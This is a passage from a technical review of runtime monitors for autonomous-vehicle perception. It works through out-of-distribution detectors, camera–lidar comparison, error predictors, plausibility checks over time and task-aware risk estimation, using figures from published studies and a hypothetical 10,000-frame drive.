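An alarm rate of 47.5%, for example, gives an estimate of 0.5. This assumes that the detector finds 90% of unfamiliar frames of the new kind, which nobody can check without examples of them.

### What the threshold discards

A PASS or FAIL does not preserve how far the score was from the threshold. Suppose the scores of familiar frames follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and those of unfamiliar frames have a mean of 2.93 and the same variance. A threshold of about 1.64 then flags 5% of familiar frames and 90% of unfamiliar ones, as in the example. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a score *s* is for an unfamiliar frame than for a familiar one:

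ratio = exp(2.93·s − 2.93²/2)

The table compares the probability of an error based on the score itself with the probability based only on PASS or FAIL.

| Score | Result | Likelihood ratio | Unfamiliar, from the score | Wrong, from the score | Wrong, from PASS or FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | PASS | 1.5 | 7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 | FAIL | 2.0 | 10% | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| 4.0 | FAIL | about 1,700 | 99% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

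The first two frames have almost the same score, but thresholding makes one appear five times as likely to have a wrong output. It also treats the second and third frames alike, although the second is probably familiar and the third is almost certainly unfamiliar. A factor graph could use the likelihood ratio directly instead of a test result.

To use the raw score, engineers would have to know how the scores of unfamiliar frames are distributed. A threshold requires only the probability of detecting such frames, though even that is hard to measure. Dividing the scores into a few bands is a compromise between the two. Adding a separate test for each threshold would be a mistake, because a score that exceeds one threshold also exceeds every lower one, and the graph would count the same evidence several times.

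Even an extreme score can't raise the probability of an error above 20% in this example, because that is the error rate on unfamiliar frames. A higher probability requires evidence about the output or more detail about what makes the frame unfamiliar. Results from Dario and colleagues show how much that detail can matter. The table gives their image-statistics monitor's results on unaltered runway images and on images with the strongest level of each artificial defect, calculated from their published figures.

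| Images | Flagged by the OOD monitor | Output wrong, all images | Output wrong, flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.1% | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Fog | 94.7% | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 71.7% | 40.7% | 39.6% |
| Brightness | 100% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 100% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Random noise | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6% |

In heavy fog, the monitor rejected correct outputs on 66.6% of all images and wrong outputs on another 28.1%. Within each row, an alarm barely changes the probability of an error. Error rates differ widely between rows, but the combined alarm does not show which row an image belongs to. A node with a single error rate for unfamiliar inputs would therefore overstate the error rate in fog or understate it under noise.

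A diagnostic graph could instead treat each of the four image statistics as a separate test and use separate nodes for fog, excessive brightness and noise, each with its own error rate. This would need more labelled data and would work only for defects that the statistics can distinguish. The percentages would not carry over to a car, because they describe runway images and because Dario and colleagues counted an output as wrong if it contained any missed or false runway under a strict overlap threshold.

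### Test rates under a shift

Antonante and colleagues learn the detection and false-alarm probabilities of their tests from training examples and apply the same values to every frame. But a camera–lidar comparison may behave differently in the conditions that trigger an OOD alarm. Fog droplets, for example, can reflect the laser and make the lidar report obstacles that aren't there. If the comparison returned FAIL for 30% of correct camera outputs on unfamiliar frames, instead of 5%, the probability of an error after an alarm and a FAIL would be 38%, but a graph with the old rates would still give 66%.

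The opposite problem is more dangerous. If unfamiliar conditions impair both sensors, they may miss the same object, and the comparison will pass. If 60% of the camera errors on unfamiliar frames pass the comparison instead of 20%, the probability of an error after an alarm and a PASS rises from 2.5% to 6.7%. The PASS is then weaker evidence that the output is right, but a graph that learned its rates in ordinary conditions would not account for this.

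Engineers can represent both problems by including *u* in the comparison's scope, so that its rates depend on whether the input is unfamiliar. The graph then needs a full probability table rather than a Noisy-OR model. Noisy-OR multiplies the effects of *u* and *w*, so it can't make a PASS more likely for wrong outputs on unfamiliar frames while leaving the rate for right outputs unchanged.

Filling in the table requires many examples of rare events. In the hypothetical drive, only 1 frame in 100 is both unfamiliar and wrong. To estimate a pass rate of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 370 such errors, or 37,000 independent labelled frames. They would also need to label *u* in each frame, and a simulator's true obstacle positions do not provide that label. They could keep certain conditions, such as fog, out of the perception module's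 training data and label all frames with those conditions as unfamiliar. The rates would then hold for that kind of fog, but not necessarily for snow.

Engineers can at least calculate the worst case for conditions they can't sample. If every camera error on an unfamiliar frame passed the comparison, the probability of an error after an alarm and a PASS would be about 10%. This bound still depends on the assumed 20% error rate.

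### Dependence between tests

A factor graph multiplies the evidence from its tests as if their errors were independent once the states of the nodes are known. Several OOD scores from one network violate this assumption. For example, when a classifier is confident, adding both its energy score and its largest logit is nearly the same as adding one test twice.

Using two nodes instead of one limits the effect of double counting an alarm but doesn't remove it. In the one-node version, each alarm multiplies the odds of a wrong output by about four, so three copies of the same alarm would raise the probability of an error to 66%, the same as one alarm and a failed comparison. In the two-node version, the copies would raise the probability that the input is unfamiliar to almost 100%, but the probability of an error could not exceed 20% without evidence from another test.

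The temporal graphs of Antonante and colleagues connect a module's failure mode to the same mode at the next instant, using the probability that its state changes. If unfamiliarity and errors had separate nodes, engineers could give them different rates of change, since fog may last for minutes while an object detector may miss a pedestrian for only a few frames. But the out-of-distribution detector's false alarms also tend to persist across frames, so the graph should not treat a repeated alarm as new evidence.

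Tests that rely on different information are more likely to err independently. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists four indirect ways to detect errors: comparing redundant sensors, applying domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, checking consistency over time, and monitoring how the neural network reaches its decision. The first three work for any perception algorithm, while the fourth, which includes feature-based OOD scores, is specific to neural networks.

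Dario and colleagues provide some evidence on how much two monitors overlap. On their unaltered runway images, the image-statistics monitor rejected wrong outputs on 4.1% of all images, and the box monitor, which uses the network's logits, did so on 4.0%. Together they rejected wrong outputs on 7.1%, so they overlapped on 1.0%. If they had caught errors independently, the overlap would have been 0.8%. In the mildest artificial fog, the overlap was 2.4%, compared with 1.8% expected under independence. Treating these two monitors as independent would thus be a fair approximation in mild conditions, though it would slightly overstate their combined evidence.

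The two monitors also have different scopes in the graph. An image-statistics monitor never uses the perception module's features or output, so its scope is just *u*. A score based on logits or features mixes evidence about the input and the output, so its scope should include both *u* and *w*. If such a score tends to be high for familiar but ambiguous images, the link to *w* lets the alarm serve as direct evidence of an error.

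### Limits of the diagnosability theorem

The theorem that derives a graph's diagnosability from its structure covers only Weak-OR tests of exactly two failure modes, because its proof represents each test as a line between two failure modes. It therefore does not cover a test whose only failure mode is "out-of-distribution sample".

Adding a Weak-OR test with a single failure mode would not improve the diagnosability guarantee. Such a test is unreliable whenever its whole scope is active, so it may pass whether or not that one mode is active. If two different sets of faults can produce the same syndrome before engineers add the OOD test, they can still do so afterward, because the new test may pass in both cases. Diagnosability describes the worst case, so it can't rise. An OR test could raise it because its result always shows whether its failure mode is active, but no OOD detector is that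 reliable.

In the earlier model by Antonante and colleagues, identifying *t* faulty units requires at least *t* others to test each unit. If an engineer added an OOD detector to their localisation example as a twelfth unit that tests a camera module, the graph's diagnosability would drop from 1 to 0, because no module would test the detector. The diagnosability guarantee covers faults in every unit, and no test in the graph could reveal a fault in the detector. The detector would not necessarily make diagnosis worse in practice.

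The probabilistic bound on the number of mistakes places no restriction on the scope of the tests, but it grows with the number of failure modes. Adding an unfamiliar-input node for the camera and another for the lidar would raise the number of failure modes in the Apollo graph from 16 to 18. With 165 test graphs and 95% confidence, the margin would increase from 1.7 to 1.9 mistakes per graph. Keeping it at 1.7 would take about 209 test graphs.

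### Objects that every sensor misses

In the deer scenario, the alarm stopped when the camera and lidar detectors both missed the animal and no comparison failed. An OOD score does not depend on disagreement between sensors, so it could in principle supply the missing evidence.

The hypothetical drive shows how much this might help. If 60% of the errors on unfamiliar frames pass the comparison, 98 of the 290 wrong outputs pass it in total. They are spread over more than 9,300 passing frames, so the error rate among these frames is about 1%. The OOD detector divides them into two groups:

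| Frames that pass the comparison | Number | Wrong outputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an alarm | 840 | 56 | 6.7% |
| Without an alarm | 8,482 | 42 | 0.5% |

More than half of the errors that the comparison misses are now in 9% of the frames. The alarm is more useful here than in the original example, where it covered only 20 of the 58 missed errors. But 784 of the 840 outputs are still correct, so the graph can only report a raised risk.

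An unfamiliar-input node can also represent a common cause of errors. Suppose the camera, lidar and fused lists are each wrong on 20% of unfamiliar frames and 2% of familiar ones, and their errors are independent within each group. All three lists are then wrong on about 1 frame in 2,450. A graph that used only the average error rate of 2.9% and treated the errors as independent would give a figure of 1 frame in 41,000. After an OOD alarm, the probability rises to about 1 in 257. The calculation shows why agreement among sensors deserves less trust in unfamiliar conditions, although three wrong lists don't necessarily miss the same object. The shared node suits fog, which can affect both sensors, but not darkness, which mainly affects the camera.

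All of this depends on whether the score responds to the missed object or to the conditions that hid it. A score based on image statistics would probably respond to heavy fog but not to a deer in daylight. A score for individual boxes would not help, because neither detector drew a box around the deer. A pixel score could mark the deer unless the network had confidently labelled it as background. Antonante and colleagues did not run an OOD detector in this scenario, so their results do not show whether any of these scores would have responded.

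Of the 98 errors that pass the comparison, 38 occur on familiar frames. The score adds little on these frames because the detector flags only about two of those 38 errors, and only by chance. For example, if the camera and lidar both miss an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day, the comparison passes and the detector has nothing unfamiliar to flag.

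## What evidence bears more directly on whether the output is wrong?

If the camera and lidar detectors both miss an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day, a monitor needs evidence about the output itself. One source is a detector's past mistakes. Engineers can compare its outputs with human labels and train a second network to recognise the circumstances in which the detector goes wrong. Another source is general knowledge of how objects look and move. For example, a van can't be the size of a traffic light, and a car 20 metres ahead doesn't vanish between two frames.

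*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) uses *introspection* as the general term for monitoring a running perception network for unreliable output. The monitor can read the raw sensor data, the network's intermediate values, its final output or a combination of these.

### Training on past mistakes

Engineers collect examples of errors by running a trained detector on labelled images that it did not train on, since it makes fewer mistakes on its training images. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) labels a frame as an error if any vehicle or person in it has no predicted box of the same class with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. A false box on an empty road does not count as an error. The monitor uses features from four stages of the detector's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. It averages the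 feature values at each stage over the whole image, and a small network learns how much weight to give each stage.

On the BDD100K driving images, with Faster R-CNN as the detector, the monitor missed only 3.1% of the error frames. Its AUROC for telling error frames from sound ones was 0.716, compared with 0.701 for a monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores. With an AUROC of 0.716, a monitor that catches 96.9% of errors must raise false alarms on at least 26% of sound frames, and the published scores imply that about 31% of this monitor's alarms were false. With DETR, another detector, on the KITTI images, the AUROC was 0.912, but the monitor missed 21% of error frames at its chosen threshold.

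Incomplete labels are one cause of failure. Keser and Knoll show false alarms on KITTI frames in which the detector had correctly boxed distant vehicles and a bicycle that the annotators had left out. They suggest that the monitor may reveal such gaps. It is worse for training when the annotators and the detector both overlook the same cyclist, because the frame then counts as free of errors.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitor CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on the nuScenes driving dataset, which is labelled twice a second. Their best version records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of each feature map in two early blocks of CenterPoint, then passes these numbers from four successive frames to a small network. The label is "error" if at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car, 50 metres long and 11 metres wide, has no CenterPoint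 box of the right class within three metres.

Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15.3%) contain an error. The table converts the published false-alarm rates into the probability of an error with and without an alarm.

| Share of errors caught | False-alarm rate | Frames flagged | Error rate, flagged frames | Error rate, other frames |
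|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 1,678 | 27.4% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 3,295 | 22.3% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 4,744 | 18.4% | 3.6% |

At the 95% setting, an alarm barely changes the probability of an error. The probability falls to about a quarter of the average when there is no alarm, but this is the case for only 21% of frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal for a larger diagnostic system, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

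Two of their baselines help explain the result. CenterPoint's highest confidence score predicted errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects and so have more chances of a high score. A nearest-neighbour score, which is similar to an ordinary OOD score, measured the distance to error-free training frames and reached 0.617. Training a network with error labels on the same single-frame features improved this modestly, to 0.679.

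The monitor may be responding more to difficult scenes than to individual misses. Its statistics summarise the whole feature map, but the label depends only on the corridor ahead, so one missed pedestrian can have little effect on the statistics. A version trained to predict errors half a second ahead did about as well as one trained on the current frame. Yatbaz and colleagues see some predictive value in this, but they note that persisting errors may partly explain the result.

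### Predicting detection quality

A monitor can also estimate the quality of the detector's output, which is usually measured by *mean average precision* (mAP), the average precision averaged over the object classes. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) computes mAP for each labelled frame and marks the frames with the lowest values as failures. Its monitor uses the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature map in the last layer of the backbone to predict whether a frame is a failure.

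This label covers false and badly placed boxes as well as missed objects, but it can hide a dangerous error. Suppose a frame contains ten cars and two pedestrians, and the detector finds all of them except the car directly ahead. The average precision is 0.9 for cars and 1 for pedestrians, so the frame still gets a high mAP of 0.95. Engineers also fix the share of frames that count as failures, so even a very good detector has some. An alarm therefore means that the output is among the detector's worst, but it may still be adequate.

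Per-frame quality also fluctuates, which can cause needless alarms. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) therefore divides the mAP range into equal bands and predicts which band the mAP over a sliding window of images falls into. This estimate is steadier, but a sudden failure has to last for several frames before it lowers the mAP much.

### Error predictors under a shift

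An error predictor learns from past data, as the detector does. In fog unlike any in either network's training data, the detector may start to miss cars while the predictor fails to pick up the features that should reveal the misses.

Rahman and colleagues tested this with Faster R-CNN and two backbones of different sizes. They trained the detector and its monitor on one of two collections of driving images, then tested them on the same collection or the other one. The table gives the monitor's AUROC for finding failures.

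| Trained on | Tested on | Smaller backbone | Larger backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 | 0.846 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.696 | 0.587 |

In all four transfers to the other collection, the detector's mAP fell by 40% to 56%. The monitors trained on KITTI still worked well, but those trained on BDD100K did not. A developer might expect the opposite, because BDD100K covers more varied weather and light. The experiment doesn't explain the difference, so a developer can't predict whether a monitor will transfer well to a new collection.

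Other metrics can hide this loss. When the monitor with the larger backbone moved from BDD100K to KITTI, the share of failures it warned about rose from 52.4% to 81.4%. But its AUROC was only 0.587, so it must also have warned about many frames without failures. The area under its precision–recall curve rose too, from 0.595 to 0.822, mainly because failures had become much more common. In the same test, features from a network trained on general photographs had an area of 0.818, even though their AUROC was 0.483, slightly worse than guessing.

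A monitor might be more reliable if it also used a network with much broader training. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) combines features from the YOLOv8 detector with features from DINO, a large vision network that learned from images without labels. Two encoders convert these features into vectors of 64 numbers. Training makes the vectors point in the same direction if the detector found every person in the image, and in different directions if it missed one. Unrelated vectors with that many numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the monitor should raise an alarm by default when either network handles an image badly.

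The test used COCO's general photographs, not driving images. The monitor separated images with a missed person from the rest with an AUROC of 92.9%, while the best of three OOD scores reached 54.3%, barely better than chance. The comparison favours the monitor because it was trained on labelled errors and the OOD scores were not, but it still shows that these scores are a poor guide to misses in familiar images.

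On a shifted collection that includes cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the monitor's AUROC fell to 80.3%, while that of the best OOD score rose to 68.9%. The practical benefit shrank more. With a threshold chosen on familiar images, discarding flagged images reduced the share of people missed in the remaining familiar images from 35.7% to 15.5%, or by 57%. On images with rain, snow or fog, the same threshold reduced it from 33.9% to 28.6%, or by only 16%. On sketches, two OOD scores did better than the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that unfamiliarity does coincide with failure in such extreme styles.

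The broad training helped, but it did not make the monitor immune to the shift. Running DINO alongside the detector also adds considerable computation.

### Implausible boxes

Some checks need no examples of errors. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) divides each KITTI image into 54 rectangular regions and uses the human labels in the training recordings to record which classes occur in each region and how large their boxes are. During driving, the monitor reads only the detector's boxes. It raises an alarm if a class appears in a region where it never occurred in the training recordings, or if a box is larger or smaller than any recorded for its class there. In one case, it caught a traffic light that the detector had labelled a van, because the box was smaller than any recorded for a van in that region.

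To measure recall, they altered correct labels at random. The monitor found 27 of 34 wrong locations and 47 of 50 wrong sizes, with 11 false alarms in total. They then ran it on the real output of Faster R-CNN in five driving scenarios and checked each alarm by hand. All four location alarms and 42 of the 50 size alarms were correct. They did not count the errors that raised no alarm, so recall on real mistakes is unknown. Random changes are probably easier to find than real mistakes, because a real detector tends to put its false boxes in plausible places.

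Each region is 138 pixels wide, so a box can be more than 100 pixels out of place and still lie in a permitted region. Smaller regions would catch more displaced boxes, but more regions would then lack a training example. The check has the same weakness as an OOD detector, because it treats whatever is absent from the training labels as wrong. If no pedestrian in the training data ever stood in the centre of the road, the monitor would flag a correct detection of someone who did. Chen and colleagues attribute the low precision of the location check to the limited variety of their eleven training scenarios.

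### Objects that vanish or change class

The same monitor also compares successive frames. To detect a change of class, it tracks each object by position and appearance, without using the labels, and then checks that the object's labels agree. If the label changes from truck to tram, at least one of the two is wrong, although the check can't determine which. The monitor also raises an alarm if an object disappears from a part of the image where no labelled object disappeared in the training recordings. Cars normally leave at the sides of the image, so a car that vanishes in the middle is suspicious.

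| Check | Injected errors found | Alarms on real output | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object vanishes | 109 of 112 | 565 | 486 (86%) |
| Class changes | 180 of 180 | 167 | 153 (92%) |

These two checks produced 93% of all the alarms on real output, far more than the checks on location and size. But the two checks depend on correct tracking. When two vehicles are close together, the tracker can confuse them and report a change of class that never happened. A car that drives behind a bus also disappears in mid-image, even though the detector has made no error. The two checks also miss mistakes that stay the same, as when the detector labels a cyclist a pedestrian in every frame.

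The tracking made the monitor slow for a system that has to respond within a few frames. It took 0.04 to 0.07 seconds per frame on average in the five scenarios, and 0.155 seconds at worst.

A missed detection doesn't always matter, because a car's tracker keeps an object for a while after the detector misses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Misses tend to come together, since whatever hides the vehicle in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Nine in a row is therefore more likely than the one in a billion chance it would have if each miss had an independent probability of 10%. A monitor that waited until the tracker lost the vehicle would have at most five frames left, so it should count misses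 while the tracker still has the vehicle.

A check over time needs only one sensor. *Failing to Learn* (2017) looks for errors in camera imagery alone so that engineers can test and improve a single-frame detector without the complications of a second kind of sensor.

### Three monitors around a runway detector

Dario and colleagues measured several kinds of monitor on the same errors, though for aircraft rather than cars. A small object detector, YOLOv5-n, detects the runway in images of a landing approach. The monitors work in series, and an alarm from any of them rejects the image. An ODD monitor first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted range. The image-statistics monitor then flags unfamiliar images. The detector processes the remaining images, and the box monitor checks the resulting logits.

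For a set of *n* images, they use three metrics:

safety gain = (wrong outputs rejected) / n

residual hazard = (wrong outputs accepted) / n

availability cost = (correct outputs rejected) / n

Suppose a detector's output is wrong in 50 of 1,000 frames, and a monitor rejects 80 frames, including 30 of the wrong ones. The safety gain is 3% (wrong outputs rejected), the residual hazard is 2% (wrong outputs accepted) and the availability cost is 5% (correct outputs rejected). Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate, and safety gain and availability cost add up to the monitor's alarm rate.

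They first tested the monitors on 2,212 unaltered synthetic images. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong outputs among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
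| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together remove about half of the errors, and that their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains. They take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. But a monitor that rejected images at random would also have a safety gain. About 20.2% of the outputs it rejected would be wrong, because 20.2% of all outputs are. The share of rejected outputs that are wrong is barely higher for the ODD and image-statistics monitors, and nearly twice as high for the box monitor. Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would give a safety gain of about 8.2%, not far below their 9.7%.

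The error rates among accepted images support the same conclusion. With all three monitors, 17.7% of accepted outputs are still wrong, compared with 18.1% for the box monitor alone, which rejects only about a quarter as many images. The ODD monitor may still be necessary, because an aircraft outside the permitted range should not rely on the detector, whether or not its output is right.

They then applied five kinds of artificial defect to the images, each at three strengths, which gave 15 altered versions of the test set. The aircraft's position did not change, so they tested only the other two monitors. The next table shows the box monitor's results at the greatest strength.

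| Images | Outputs wrong | Flagged by the box monitor | Wrong outputs among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 10.6% | 38% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 17.0% | 47% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.7% | 18.7% | 44% |
| Brightness | 60.5% | 30.2% | 68% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 61.6% | 28.4% | 46% |
| Random noise | 81.6% | 13.2% | 36% |

In fog, an alarm from the box monitor is still good evidence of an error. Under severe out-of-focus blur and noise, however, flagged outputs are right more often than unflagged ones. This is probably again because the detector often reports no runway, which is always an error in this test set. Those outputs have no logits for the box monitor to check, so these errors go unflagged.

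Dario and colleagues conclude that an OOD monitor should first remove clearly unfamiliar images and leave finer decisions to the box monitor. This division works for severe noise, because the image-statistics monitor rejects every such image. It fails for medium-strength frosted-glass blur, which raises the error rate to 38.6% but has little effect on the four image statistics. Both monitors together caught only 29% of the errors on these blurred images. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability in their experiment too great for safety-critical use.

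### What an alarm establishes

The kinds of evidence differ in what an alarm means and in what engineers need to build the monitor.

| Evidence | What an alarm establishes | Second sensor? | Labelled errors? | Can it notice an object that every detector missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input novelty | The input differs from the training data | No | No | Only if the object, or whatever hides it, changes the score |
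| Disagreement between sensors | At least one of the outputs is probably wrong | Yes | No | No, because the outputs agree |
| Inconsistency over time | The output changed in a way that the scene probably did not | No | No | Only if a detector found the object earlier |
| Predicted error | The network's state resembles earlier states in which it made mistakes | No | Yes | Possibly, if it missed similar objects in the labelled data |

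"Labelled errors" refers to training the monitor, but engineers need labelled errors for all four kinds to measure how often an alarm is right. A program can find these errors by comparing the detector's output with existing human labels. The detector must not have trained on the images used, and engineers have to repeat the comparison after each detector update because the new version makes different mistakes.

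A simple measure of an alarm's strength is the ratio of its rate on wrong outputs to its rate on right ones. At a ratio of 1, the alarm gives no information about whether the output is wrong. On the unaltered runway images, the ratio is 1.1 for the image-statistics monitor and 2.4 for the box monitor. For the lidar error predictor of Yatbaz and colleagues, it is 2.1 at the threshold that catches half of the errors and 1.3 at the one that catches 95%. If a ratio of 2.1 applied to a perception module that is wrong on 2.9% of frames, an alarm would raise the probability of an error to 5.9%. The hypothetical camera–lidar comparison in the 10,000-frame example has an assumed ratio of 16.

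Disagreement and inconsistency also help locate a possible error. If the lidar detects a cyclist that the camera misses, or a tracked car vanishes, the monitor can flag that part of the scene. However, both signals require some correct output for comparison. In their survey, Yatbaz and colleagues point out that a search for inconsistencies assumes there are enough correct outputs to expose the wrong ones, which may not always hold.

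An error predictor does not need any detector to find the object, because people labeled its training data and marked pedestrians that the detector missed. If the detector often missed pedestrians beside parked vans, the predictor may learn to raise an alarm in streets full of parked vans. It could then warn about a pedestrian whom the camera and lidar detectors both missed, even on a clear day when the input is familiar. But the alarm would apply to the whole frame. The label that Yatbaz and colleagues use records only that CenterPoint missed something in the corridor ahead, without its position or class, so a planner can't use their monitor to decide which part of the road to avoid.

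## What should the vehicle do when a monitor raises an alarm?

Even when a monitor correctly reports a perception error, the vehicle may not need to respond. Its planned path is still safe if the perception system misplaces a car on the far side of a divided road, but not if it misses a pedestrian straight ahead. Engineers can't decide which errors need a response just by ranking failure modes by severity in advance, because the consequence also depends on the manoeuvre. Missing a cyclist on the right is dangerous if the vehicle is about to turn right, but may not matter at all if it is about to turn left. A monitor therefore has to check whether the error makes the current plan dangerous, as well as whether the input is unfamiliar and whether the output is wrong.

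### Task-aware risk estimation

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Antonante, Veer and colleagues, starts from the observation that perception failures are too frequent for a car to begin a safety manoeuvre at each one. Its method compares the scene the perception system reports with a version in which the suspected error is corrected.

First, a fault monitor such as a diagnostic graph identifies the active failure modes. The plausible scene generator then uses them to build the alternative scene. Suppose the radar reports an obstacle ahead, the camera doesn't, and the perception system has followed the camera and left the obstacle out. If the fault monitor identifies the camera as faulty, the generator adds the obstacle to the scene. The radar gives the obstacle's position and speed but not its class, so the generator may produce several versions,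 some with a car and some with a pedestrian.

Next, a prediction network samples many possible futures for each scene, given the car's current plan. Each future gets a cost, which is higher when another road user comes dangerously close. Let A be the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the alternative one. The *relative scenario risk* is

R(p) = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where θ is the cost that a share *p* of the perceived futures do not exceed. With p = 0.95, θ is near the top of the range that the planner already expects. R is then the probability that the alternative scene exceeds this level when the perceived scene does not.

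The two scenes share most of their road users, so their costs are related, but the method samples them separately and cannot observe the relation. It therefore uses the lowest value of R that any relation would permit:

R(p) ≥ 1 − P(B ≤ θ) / p

The alarm sounds if this lower bound exceeds a threshold γ, which is 0.9 in the experiments. If 98% of the alternative futures cost more than θ, the bound is 1 − 0.02/0.95, or 0.98, and the alarm sounds. If only half do, the bound is 0.47 and the alarm does not sound. The rule is strict enough that a missed pedestrian who would step into the road in half of the futures might not trigger the alarm, unless her presence at the kerb already raised the cost in the others.

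The team tested the method on 100 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives. They injected failures such as missing obstacles, nonexistent ones, wrong speeds and misread traffic lights. The car collided in 24 scenarios, and they counted an alarm as correct only in those. The table gives results for three values of *p* and for two baselines. One baseline uses the probability of a collision in the alternative scene. The other, based on reachability analysis, assumes that road users may steer towards a collision.

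| Method | Precision | Recall | Average warning before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, p = 0.90 | 55% | 96% | 5.28 s |
| Relative risk, p = 0.95 | 68% | 96% | 5.18 s |
| Relative risk, p = 0.99 | 81% | 92% | 4.72 s |
| Collision probability, threshold 0.99 | 28% | 92% | 4.33 s |
| Reachability | 24% | 96% | 7.10 s |

At p = 0.99 the monitor caught 22 of the 24 collisions and raised five false alarms. Some of the false alarms were arguably justified, because they were for errors about a road user who came close but was not hit. Raising an alarm at all 100 failures would have given a precision of 24%, so the reachability baseline hardly distinguished dangerous errors from harmless ones.

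The best setting has a statistical flaw. To allow for sampling error, the published formula raises the quantile *p* by a margin of √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), which is 0.039 for the 1,000 futures and 90% confidence used here. With p = 0.99, the formula requires a cost that 102.9% of the sampled futures do not exceed, which is impossible, so the rule as written could never raise an alarm. The code presumably uses the highest sampled cost instead. The measured results are still valid, but without the 90% guarantee. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 15,000 futures.

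A larger limitation is that the experiment used no real fault monitor. The team built each alternative scene from the simulator's true positions, with a little noise added, as if a monitor had already identified the failure and another sensor had measured the object correctly. In practice, the method needs at least one module to perceive the object correctly. In the deer scenario, while the camera and lidar detectors both missed the animal, a generator could not have restored it to the scene unless it had stored the earlier radar detection.

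The measure also detects only errors that make the scene seem safer than it is. If the perception system reports an obstacle in the lane that isn't there, the alternative scene is usually safer than the perceived one, so the relative risk stays low and the monitor raises no alarm, even if the car is about to brake hard unnecessarily.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Antonante, Veer and colleagues suggest that a developer could set several risk thresholds, each tied to a different response. The mildest response is to record the frame for engineers to examine later. The car can also slow down, rely less on one sensor, ask a remote operator for help, or stop.

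Suppose a collision costs 1,000 units, a needless slowdown 1 and a needless stop in traffic 100. Suppose also that stopping prevents every collision and slowing prevents half. Let *q* be the probability that the perception output contains an error that would cause a collision on the current plan. Slowing is worthwhile if

500·q > 1·(1 − q)

which holds when *q* is above 0.2%. Stopping becomes better than slowing only when *q* exceeds about 17%. The next table applies these thresholds to the hypothetical camera–lidar comparison and OOD detector described earlier, on the assumption that 5% of perception errors would cause a collision.

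| Evidence | Probability of an error | Probability of a dangerous error | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OOD alarm, comparison passes | 0.4% | 0.02% | Continue |
| OOD alarm, comparison passes | 2.5% | 0.12% | Continue and record the frame |
| No OOD alarm, comparison fails | 26% | 1.3% | Slow down |
| OOD alarm, comparison fails | 66% | 3.3% | Slow down |
| The same, and any error would put an obstacle in the car's path | 66% | 66% | Stop |

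An OOD alarm alone justifies very little here. The last two rows have the same probability of error, but the vehicle should respond differently because the suspected error is in a different place. If the disagreement concerned a car across a divided road, the probability of danger would be close to zero and the vehicle could continue.

The penalties are invented, and a developer would have to justify real ones. Real penalties would also depend on the road, since stopping is far riskier in the fast lane of a motorway than in an empty car park.

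The car can rely less on a faulty sensor only if it knows which sensor is wrong. This response suits a defect that the tests can trace to a single sensor, such as a dirty lens. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so the car might ignore the correct one. At the start of the deer scenario, ignoring the radar would have removed the only detection of the animal.

A remote operator can supply knowledge that the car's software lacks, but needs time to look at the images and decide. If that took ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 139 metres in the meantime. Remote help therefore suits a car that has already slowed or stopped, for example in front of an unfamiliar road closure, but cannot help in time when a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb.

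### Frequent alarms

A lidar that makes 10 scans a second produces 36,000 scans an hour. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 360 false alarms in that hour, or one every ten seconds on average. In the hypothetical drive above, the comparison fails on about 7% of frames, or 43 a minute at 10 frames a second, so a car that slowed at each failure would rarely drive at normal speed.

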